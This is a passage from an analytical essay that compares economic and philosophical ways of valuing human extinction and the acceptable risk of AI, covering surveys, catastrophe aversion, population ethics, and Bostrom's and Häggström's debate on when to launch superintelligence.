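Marglin and Sen's argument is especially strong for extinction. Suppose spending $8 trillion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A person who spent $1,000 on her own would barely change the risk, so she would be sensible not to. She might still vote for a tax of $1,000 on each of the world's 8 billion people, which would raise the whole amount. Her purchases would be no guide to how she would vote, even if she cared only about herself. Economists use wages because nobody can buy protection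 from extinction for themselves.

Shulman and Thornley defend willingness to pay on democratic grounds, arguing that a government would lose its citizens' support if it asked them to give up far more than they wanted for the sake of people who might never exist. They also think governments should pay for things like refuges, which would help civilisation recover after a disaster, once citizens are willing to fund them. The democratic argument is a good reason for democratic governments to start from willingness to pay. But it makes the right amount of spending depend on what citizens want, and they may want more than their wages suggest.

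Covid-19 gives some evidence of how a society responds to a danger everyone faces at once. Jones puts the American loss of output at nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This is about $3,400 per person, or $1.1 million per life if the response had removed the whole risk. The real price per life saved was higher because 1.3 million Americans died anyway. Many of the people at risk were also old and had fewer years to lose. Jones uses the episode as a benchmark but doubts that 4% was the right amount.

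### What people say about preventing extinction

Researchers can ask people about extinction directly instead of inferring the value of survival from wages. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that policy should rest on the majority's view, which may differ from any particular analyst's.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking directly about willingness to pay, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In the first, 185 Americans said what share of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, and the median answer was 11%. These respondents thought the world was spending 2%. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%.

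The 11% is in the same range as Jones's results but doesn't confirm them, because the survey covered every cause of extinction and didn't tell participants how much the money would reduce the risk. At a 5% risk, the utility curve in Jones's base case implies paying 23% of consumption every year to remove the whole risk, and 13% to remove half of it. Depending on how much risk participants thought the money would remove, 11% could be close to what the curve implies or far below it. The average answer was 23%, so some participants gave figures much larger than 11%.

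People also seem to give extinction less priority when they have to compare it with other problems. In the American sample that answered the spending question, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 Americans in another study ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American is about ten times as likely to die in a global catastrophe over the next decade as in a car accident, so at least the ranking of car crashes below extinction fits their figures.

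Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the first American sample and 40% in the Chinese one. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not make them give preventing extinction more priority over issues such as healthcare and education. Training people in expected-value reasoning for 10 to 15 minutes did not change their priorities either. This is a problem for inferring a value of survival from such answers, because people's stated thresholds did not determine what they wanted to fund.

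Opinions on AI are also divided. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the population agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Another 26% disagreed, and 36% of them mentioned that other priorities mattered more.

Most people think extinction would be bad. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, between 66% and 70% said so, while 7% to 9% said it would be good and the rest said neither. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans said it would be bad when they could choose only between bad and not bad.

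Schubert and colleagues asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: nobody dies, 80% of people die, or everyone dies. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, said which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans chose the second. The others seemed to focus on the number of deaths, which is also how a planner using the VSL measures the loss.

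When the researchers reminded participants that survivors could go on to a long future, the share choosing the second step rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described that future as better than today in every way, the share rose to 77% and 67%. An economist who valued extinction using the first version of the question would get a very different answer from one who used the last, and would have to decide which version was fair.

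## Whether one shared catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths

A planner who values each death at the VSL doesn't care whether deaths happen together or separately. Jones concedes at the end of his working paper that many people would not be indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Someone who thinks the 10% chance of extinction is worse is catastrophe averse. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a planner should be catastrophe averse.

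### A choice for ten people

Suppose ten people face a danger that they can handle in three ways. They can hold a fair lottery in which the loser dies. They can each take an independent 10% risk of dying. Or they can share one risk, with a 10% chance that all of them die and a 90% chance that nobody does.

| | Lottery | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 10% | 10% | 10% |
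| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that exactly one person dies | 100% | 39% | 0% |
| Chance that all ten die | 0% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but its possible death tolls are more spread out. By this definition, the shared risk is the most catastrophic and the lottery is the least.

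In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling posed a puzzle about a family of four who must fly. One of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all live and a 25% chance that they all die. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together, because none of them would be left to grieve for the others. The US President and Vice President fly separately, however, so that one can take over if the other dies. Human extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but it would also leave nobody to take over.

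### Harsanyi's theorem and the ten people

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes social welfare a weighted sum of individual utilities, rules out any preference among the three options. If the ten people care only about their own survival, each of them is indifferent between the lottery and the shared risk, so Harsanyi's planner must be indifferent too.

The same reasoning works for any number of deaths. Each of the ten people faces a 30% risk of dying whether three of them are chosen by lot to die or there is a 30% chance that all ten die. The planner must therefore judge three certain deaths as bad as a 30% chance of ten, so each death adds the same amount to the loss, whether it is the first or the tenth. Utility curvature, γ, makes no difference, because it describes how people value their own consumption, which is the same in all three options.

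The ten people may care about each other. If they are a family who would rather live or die together, their utilities already favour the shared risk, and Harsanyi's planner would too. The theorem only rules out the planner adding a preference that none of them has.

Giving the planner a preference between one shared catastrophe and the same number of separate deaths requires dropping one of Harsanyi's assumptions. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), economists have hesitated between relaxing the requirement that the planner be rational and overriding individuals' preferences.

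### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi with an example that *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) restates. A planner can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way only one of them ends up with the prize, so a planner who looks only at the final distribution is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

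Judging people's prospects in this way, before anyone knows the outcome, is called the ex ante approach. On this approach, the lottery is better than naming a victim. But it is no better than the shared risk, because everyone has a 90% chance of survival under both. Diamond's objection therefore gives no reason to be especially afraid of extinction.

The ex ante approach can also ignore inequality that is certain to result, as Fleurbaey illustrates with climate change. Suppose that warming will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse, and that people will end up much more unequal in both cases. If everyone's chances balance out beforehand, an ex ante planner sees no harm, even though the planner is certain to regret the result. A planner who values the coin toss also seems to have a reason to toss again once Ann has won. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered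 in 1992 that the planner can take past tosses into account, so that Bob has already had his chance.

Broome argues that one can accept Harsanyi's theorem and still favour the coin toss. If being denied a fair chance makes Bob's life worse, his utility should reflect that unfairness. The planner can then add up utilities, but someone still has to decide how much unfairness counts.

### Equal risks and larger death tolls

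Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a concern for equality between people can conflict with catastrophe aversion. If two people each have an independent 10% risk of death, there is an 81% chance that both live, an 18% chance that one dies and a 1% chance that both die. If one of them instead carries a 20% risk and the other none, there is an 80% chance that both live and a 20% chance that one dies, but no chance that both die.

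Equalising the risks leaves expected deaths unchanged but makes both zero deaths and two deaths more likely. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must therefore think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. For ten people, this planner would choose the shared risk over the lottery because they think each further death adds less to the loss, whereas a catastrophe-averse planner thinks each further death adds more.

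The conflict depends on the two people's risks being independent. If they draw lots to decide who carries the 20% risk, each has a 10% risk overall, and they still never both die. A planner who values equal chances for their own sake, as Diamond did, can prefer this arrangement and still be catastrophe averse. Later, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguished equality in the process from equality in who eventually dies. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) analysed six rules for equality between two people exposed to a deadly hazard and worked out which of them can be satisfied together.

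### Equality once the outcome is known

Fleurbaey judges equality ex post, once the outcome is known. For each possible outcome, his planner finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels, weighted by their probabilities. One version of the formula averages the square roots of people's welfare and squares the result. If a full life counts as 1 and death as 0, an outcome in which nine people live and one dies is as good as one in which all ten have 0.81 (0.9 squared). The ten would then have 8.1 in total, which is 0.9 less than the nine survivors have, and this difference is the planner's penalty for inequality.

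The shared risk has no such penalty, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. Its value is nine full lives, the same as in a simple sum. Fleurbaey's planner therefore prefers the shared risk to the separate risks, and the separate risks to the lottery.

This ranking overrides the ten people's own indifference. Fleurbaey argues that they are indifferent only because they don't know who will lose the lottery. The planner already knows that nine will live and one will die, but not which one. If the person who will die knew it, they would much prefer the shared risk, and Fleurbaey gives priority to whoever ends up worst off. Under the shared risk, no one ends up worse off than the others, so he thinks the planner should treat the group like one person taking a chance.

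Fleurbaey dismisses the feeling that a shared catastrophe is worse as the "illusion" of catastrophe avoidance. He thinks it is attractive only because people worry that a disaster for one generation will prevent later ones from existing. That cannot happen in his model, which assumes a fixed set of people that already includes future generations. His reply works for a plane crash, but his model leaves out human extinction, because extinction changes who will ever exist.

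Whether a shared fate is equal also depends on who is being compared. Suppose the planner includes ten ancestors who all lived full lives. If the ten living people die together, half the group has had a full life and half has not. Under the square-root formula, the shared risk now counts as a loss of 1.5 full lives, compared with 1 before, although the danger is the same. A planner deciding about AI would therefore have to know how well people lived in the past.

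Fleurbaey proves that if a planner must accept any risk that benefits everyone who shares it equally, whatever the welfare of unaffected people, the planner has to go back to a weighted sum of welfare. He argues that it is reasonable to worry about falling below our ancestors, and compares the worry to modern ideas of sustainability. Ignoring the dead would keep their welfare from affecting the planner's judgment, but that judgment could then change merely because time had passed and more people had died.

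### The catastrophe-averse planner

A catastrophe-averse planner can instead add up everyone's welfare, take the square root of the total, and then average over the possible outcomes. The shared risk is then worth 0.9 times the square root of 10, equivalent to 8.1 certain survivors. The table compares the four planners, with every score converted into full lives.

| Option | Adds up welfare (Harsanyi) | Equal chances (Diamond) | Equal outcomes (Fleurbaey) | Catastrophe averse |
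|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Lottery | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Separate risks | 9 | 9 | 8.19 | 8.97 |
| Shared risk | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |

The square root only sets how strong each planner's concern is, so a different curve would change the scores but not the order. The last two planners rank the lottery and the shared risk in opposite orders, and no fact about the danger could show which of them is right.

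Catastrophe aversion also changes how much later generations count, a link examined in Bommier and Zuber's (2008) *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* Suppose a first generation is certain to exist and a second has a 50% chance of existing. A planner who adds up welfare gives a small gain to the second generation half the weight of the same gain to the first. The catastrophe-averse planner gives it only 41%. This is because an extra unit for the first generation helps even if the second never exists, which is when total welfare is lowest and this planner values additions most.

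A catastrophe-averse planner who doesn't favour anyone for being born earlier still discounts the future by more than the chance of extinction. Stern's discount rate of 0.1% a year covers only that chance, so using it assumes a planner who is not catastrophe averse. An economist who added catastrophe aversion to an AI model but kept the 0.1% rate would be assuming two different attitudes to the same danger.

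### What people choose

In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott gave 118 people a version of the ten-person choice. In one option, one unidentified person in a group of 100 would die and the other 99 would live. In the other, each of the 100 would face a separate 1-in-100 risk, which carries a 26% chance of two or more deaths. A majority of 100 respondents chose the certain death, as a catastrophe-averse planner would. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 participants chose the separate risks.

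Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show the opposite of catastrophe aversion, three support it and three are mixed. In one of the thirteen, researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In another, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

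The three results in favour come from Hammerton's group, a study of nuclear power, and interviews with 22 senior French officials. The officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their duties, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. In Sweden, members of the public wanted to prevent frequent single-death accidents, while public administrators split about evenly.

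Some of the evidence against catastrophe aversion is also weaker than it looks. Keller and Sarin asked participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a small dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give half a larger dose, leaving 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose the equal doses. This counts as accepting a more catastrophic risk, but the number of deaths typically varies from its average by about 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Participants' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the experiment measured their attitude to unequal treatment much more than to large disasters.

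People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later used a version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain programme. An economist measuring catastrophe aversion could therefore find that most people avoid the gamble or that most prefer it, depending on the wording.

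Rheinberger and Treich consider several psychological explanations for the overall pattern. One is numbing, in which people feel each further death less strongly as the total rises. If numbing is why they accept large disasters, their answers may reflect a limit of imagination that a planner has little reason to copy. If they were thinking about fairness, as the serum study suggests, their answers express a moral view that the planner might want to respect. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

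All of these choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked about a larger disaster, comparing a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain death of 200 people. He thought the government should give priority to the possible disaster, arguing that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Rheinberger and Treich nevertheless list the choices in his study as the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Even his case leaves survivors, so it shows little about whether people think the death of everyone is a special kind of loss. The British and American surveys by Schubert and colleagues did ask about that, and the answers depended on whether participants had been reminded of the future.

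### A multiplier for extinction

Adding a multiplier, k, for extinction to Jones's model shows how much catastrophe aversion can matter for AI. Neither Jones nor Fleurbaey proposes such a multiplier, and it is much cruder than the formulas above. At k = 1 the model is unchanged. At k = 2 the planner subtracts an extra amount for extinction, equal to total welfare without AI, and in general the extra loss is (k − 1) times that total. The cutoff becomes

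cutoff = (U with AI − U without AI) / (U with AI + (k − 1) × U without AI)

In the base case, U is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, or 458 if AI also halves the death rate.

| k | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |

With k = 2, a planner who puts the risk at 3% rejects an AI that the planner in the original model would have adopted. If AI also lengthens lives, planners with k = 2 and k = 10 both adopt it at that risk.

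The death-rate column depends on how the planner compares separate deaths with shared ones, because AI medicine would prevent people from dying one at a time, while an AI catastrophe would kill them together. Jones's point that these deaths are in the same units holds for his planner, who adds up deaths, but not for a catastrophe-averse planner, who counts shared deaths as worse. Within one generation that shares growth equally, Fleurbaey's planner would leave k at 1, because extinction treats everyone alike, but would give extra weight to preventing separate deaths. This planner might therefore accept more risk than Jones's for an AI that cures diseases.

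Jones's total already includes the discounted welfare of future generations, so a planner who raises k because extinction would prevent those generations from existing could count the same loss twice.

Economists cannot infer k from private behaviour. Two workers with the same utility curve would ask for the same pay to do a dangerous job, even if only one of them thought extinction was ten times as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

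Saving behavior does not reveal it either. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compare the standard model with one in which people are also averse to risk in their total welfare over time. Both models can reproduce the same economy at the same interest rate as long as pollution does no harm, but they can recommend very different policies once a collapse is possible. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, report that in this work the attitude to risk greatly affects how much pollution to prevent. A model could therefore match every market price without providing any evidence about k.

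The alternative is to ask people directly which comparison seems closer to their own view. At k = 10, a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain but separate deaths of 10% of the population, or about 800 million people today. At k = 1, it is as bad as 80 million such deaths. As in the surveys, people's answers may change with the wording.

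## How much future people count

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent all later generations from being born. Philosophers who work on population ethics study how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A planner has to choose a method of comparison before adding up welfare, because the method determines whose welfare goes into the sum.

### Four views and one choice

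The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people who exist only because of the choice. The average view ranks them by welfare per person. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up, so a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds that amount. The person-affecting view values making people better off, not adding new people, and its simplest version counts only people who are already alive.

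Suppose that if humanity dies out soon, the 8 billion people now alive will each have a lifetime welfare of 50. If humanity survives, they will have 60 each, and another 24 billion people will live later with a welfare of 40 each. The table gives totals in billions, except in the average row.

| View | Extinction | Survival | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 1,440 | Extinction is worse by 1,040 |
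| Average | 50 | 45 | Extinction is better |
| Critical level of 20 | 240 | 800 | Extinction is worse by 560 |
| Critical level of 45 | 40 | 0 | Extinction is better |
| Person-affecting | 400 | 480 | Extinction is worse by 80 |

The total and person-affecting views both favour survival, but the loss from extinction is 13 times as large on the total view. The average view favours extinction because the later people are worse off than the present ones. If the later people had a welfare of 80, as they might in a growing economy, the average would be 75 and this view would clearly favour survival too.

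The average view's ranking also depends on people who died long ago. Adding 100 billion past people with a welfare of 20 makes the average 22 with extinction and 26 with survival, so survival now ranks above extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, note that average views rank options nearly the same way as additive views, such as the total view, if the population that the choice doesn't affect is large enough.

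Each view has consequences that many people reject. On the total view, a population of 500 billion with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a population of 8 billion with a welfare of 60. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. A critical level of 20 avoids this conclusion but implies that adding ten people with a welfare of 5 is worse than adding one person in misery with a welfare of −100.

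The best-known objection to person-affecting views, also from Parfit, is the non-identity problem. Building an AI now instead of in ten years would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If the AI left the world of 2200 in ruins, it would not have made the people living then worse off, because without it they would not exist. The same reasoning seems to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, while others have developed "wide" person-affecting views that avoid it.

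### The birth rate inside the discount rate

Jones takes the total view in his main model, although the inputs don't show this directly. He subtracts the birth rate when calculating the effective discount rate, R, so each new person counts as much as someone already alive that year.

A planner who counts only existing people has to leave births out. If pure time preference is 2% and the birth rate is 1%, this raises R from 2% to 3%. Total welfare is then 213.3 without AI and 225.6 with it, so the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 5.5%. If AI also halves the death rate, leaving births out lowers the cutoff from 29% to 21.6%.

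| Whose welfare counts | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including new people | 4.9% | 29% |
| Everyone, above a critical level | 5.7% | 30% |
| The average person alive in each year | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Only people alive now | 5.5% | 21.6% |

The second row sets the critical level at half the welfare of a life at today's consumption. In the third row, AI medicine does not raise the cutoff, because longer lives increase the number of people alive each year but not their average welfare that year. A planner who averaged people's lifetime welfare instead would value longer lives.

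Because R combines births and deaths, Jones's planner treats an extra birth and an avoided death as equally good. An AI that left the death rate unchanged but raised the birth rate from 1% to 1.5% would also have a risk cutoff of 29%. Someone who counts only existing people would accept a 5.5% risk for the same AI, and only because of the faster economic growth it brings. Many people who would take a large gamble to cure diseases would not take it for larger families.

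The views differ most where Jones's cutoffs are highest. His 91% cutoff, for infinite consumption and a halved death rate, is based on a time preference 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. If births are 1% and time preference is 0.55%, counting only existing people lowers the cutoff to 36%. Most of the apparent willingness to risk extinction therefore comes from the welfare of people whom AI medicine would add to the population.

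The effect of leaving out new people depends on the birth rate, which Jones doesn't give separately. The effect would be zero if time preference were 1% and nobody were born.

In Jones's simpler model, the choice of view has no effect at all, because births cancel out there just as time preference does.

### Future generations in the spending model

Jones's model of safety spending has a separate term for future people, which readers can see and change. The term is the number of future people who count, relative to today's population, multiplied by the value of each life. His baseline sets it to zero. In a variant, he counts one future group as large as the present population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. He describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life.

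The best level of spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The share of Jones's simulations in which the best policy is to spend nothing falls from 33.1% to 15.0%. Jones calls this a "quite limited degree of altruism", which is fair, since on the total view the future could contain far more than one such group. Solving his equation with ten groups gives spending of 49% of GDP.

When the model includes all ten years of spending, a selfish planner facing a 1% risk spends nothing, while one who also values future generations spends about 5% of GDP. Whether the planner spends anything in this case therefore depends on whether the planner values future generations.

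### Individuals, dynasties and genes

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much a decision-maker would discount the future if the only reasons to do so were the risks of individual death and human extinction. They assume a constant yearly chance of each and leave out pure time preference. The answer depends on whose future the decision-maker cares about.

A selfish person discounts for both their own death and human extinction, since either would end their consumption. Someone who cares about a whole dynasty discounts less, because children replace the relatives who die. The paper also considers a gene's perspective, from which births only partly make up for deaths, because a death destroys a whole copy of a person's genome while a birth passes on only about half. The table gives the resulting discount rates for a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and a 1% birth rate.

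| Whose future counts | Discount rate, death rate 1% | Discount rate, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| A genetic lineage | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| A dynasty, by total welfare | 0.1% | −0.4% |
| A dynasty, by average welfare | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the rate is negative, the dynasty grows faster than the risk of extinction lowers its chance of survival, so its total welfare is infinite and a planner cannot use that total to compare options. Growiec and Prettner rule this case out by assumption, and note that other reasons for discounting would normally prevent it.

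For society as a whole, they find a rate that changes over time and settles at the dynasty's rate. The change seems to come from an error in the formula, which multiplies lifetime welfare by the number of people alive in a year instead of only those born that year. This counts a person's later consumption again for each year they have already lived. Counting each person once gives the dynasty's rate throughout.

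Extinction risk, which births cannot offset, is the one danger that raises the discount rate equally for every decision-maker in the table. This leads to the paradox that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more, and so will be less willing to invest in preventing it. The authors make an exception for measures that people trust to reduce the risk.

The paradox holds for a danger that returns every year. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points adds about 111 years. At a yearly risk of 1%, it can expect to last about 100 more years, and the same cut adds only about one year. But Jones treats AI as a one-time risk, and the paradox doesn't apply there because removing a larger one-time risk saves more. Doubling the risk in his spending model from 1% to 2% raises the best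 level of spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP.

The paradox also does little to explain why governments neglect extinction risk now. Growiec and Prettner say that politicians behave as if the risk were about zero, and people who ignore a risk cannot be discounting the future because of it.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career arguing from an impersonal stance, which counts all possible future people. In 2013 he claimed that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes the person-affecting stance instead, says so in the abstract, and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

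His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes medicine would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

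The 97% is therefore a break-even point for the average remaining lifespan of people now alive. It is not an estimate of the danger, and Bostrom does not advise launching at a risk of 96% if waiting would make the AI safer. Several assumptions keep the figure high:

- If AI added only 20 years to life expectancy, the cutoff would be 33%.
- Bostrom's simplest model has no time preference. At 3% a year, the rate he calls medium in his later models, the cutoff would be 44%.
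- If each present person stood for 10,000 future years of life that would happen with or without AI, and the planner counted them, the cutoff would be 12%. It would be higher if AI made that future longer or safer.

The figure refers to the chance of human extinction. Bostrom thinks the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, could be higher still, because such an AI might not kill everyone. He adds in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model would then give the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The survivors' long lives bring the average to 42 years, two more than without AI. A planner who cares how deaths are distributed would not accept the two outcomes as equivalent.

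Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting makes the AI safer, but people die in the meantime, about 170,000 a day. In the basic timing model, the planner should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%), and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this level is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the planner waits about nine years, during which roughly a fifth of the people now alive die. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, the planner launches at once at any risk below 69%, since waiting achieves so little.

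In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. He concludes that it would often be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The right time to launch also differs between people. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, then by the formula above, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. People who care about their grandchildren may prefer a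 later date, but he expects younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly cancel this out.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of his stance "a kind of deniability clause". If readers object that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which calculations they publish first, particularly if policymakers might act on them.

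Philosophers routinely publish the consequences of views they do not fully hold, and Bostrom states his premise much more plainly than most economists state theirs. But he does not always repeat it when he relies on it. His conclusion says that the right analogy is "not Russian roulette but surgery for a serious condition". The analogy works only if the people who would never be born don't count, and a policymaker could easily quote it without that condition.

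Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. Many people alive today, including Häggström, care whether humanity continues. This objection applies even on a person-affecting view, because extinction would defeat the wishes of people who already exist. Bostrom's section on caring about others covers only people who are alive now. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence for this, but in surveys most people call extinction bad and want more spent on preventing it, which at least shows that Bostrom has left out something people value.

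Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but launching a superintelligence would affect everybody. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Consent matters because, under the formula, people with ten years left to live would choose very different levels of risk from people with sixty.

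Bostrom's 97% cutoff and the 21.6% cutoff from Jones's model both count only people alive now. Putting Bostrom's death rates into Jones's formula, with a time preference of 2% and no births, gives 57%. The remaining gap between 57% and 97% comes mainly from time preference, which Bostrom's simplest model leaves out. Counting only people alive now, known as a person-affecting stance, does not imply a particular cutoff, or even a higher one than counting future people would. In Jones's model it lowers the cutoff when AI lengthens lives, because much of the gain goes to people who do not exist yet.

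### Whether the population would recover

If later generations count equally, extinction may seem far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Parfit compared three outcomes (no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone) and thought the step from 99% to 100% was a larger loss than the step from none to 99%. Alexandrie and Eden point out that this reasoning assumes the survivors would rebuild the population, which depends on how many children they would have.

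Suppose that without a catastrophe, 1,000 times as many people would live in the future as are alive today. If a catastrophe kills 99% of people and the population soon recovers, the loss is about one present-day population, and the deaths of the remaining 1% would add a loss of about 1,000. If the population instead stays at 1% of its former size forever, the first loss is about 991 present-day populations and the second only about 10. Both calculations use the same ethical view, but the assumption about recovery changes which loss is larger.

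Alexandrie and Eden compare three accounts of how people decide to have children:

| Account | How survivors behave | Does the population recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | More land and resources each, so larger families | Yes |
| Social norms | The same family size as before | No |
| Barro–Becker, a standard economic model | Higher wealth allows more children, but higher wages make time spent raising them more costly | Not fully, and large losses grow |

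In one calibration of the Barro–Becker model, the long-run percentage loss of population is smaller than the initial loss if a disaster kills less than 13% of people, and larger if it kills more. A war that killed half the population and destroyed half of all capital would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged, so survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families, and the population would stay at half its former size.

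By one calculation, other ways of saving lives could compete with preventing extinction. The calculation combines malaria nets, at about $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of capital for each survivor, so that the extra people don't lower wealth per head. If the Barro–Becker model held forever, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion future lives, roughly 1,000 times an earlier estimate for preventing pandemics. The number is not meant literally. It is meant to show that permanent effects alone don't make extinction special.

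Their general method for comparing interventions also assumes that governments already spend sensibly on every kind of risk, judged from their own short-sighted point of view. If governments largely ignore extinction risk, as *The Paradox of Doom* argues, some ways of reducing it may still be cheap, and preventing extinction could be the better use of money. The Malthusian account could also become relevant again, for example if AI led to rapid growth in machine labour until energy or land ran short.

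Jones assumes one of these accounts in his model without naming it. His birth rate is constant, so a disaster that killed 10% of people would leave the population 10% smaller forever. This is partly why his planner is indifferent between that disaster and a 10% chance of extinction. If later generations returned to their full size, the planner would lose only the welfare of the people who died. With a time preference of 2% and births of 1%, existing people account for 213 of the 325 units of total welfare without AI. If the population recovered, extinction would therefore be about one and a half times as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, even without catastrophe aversion.

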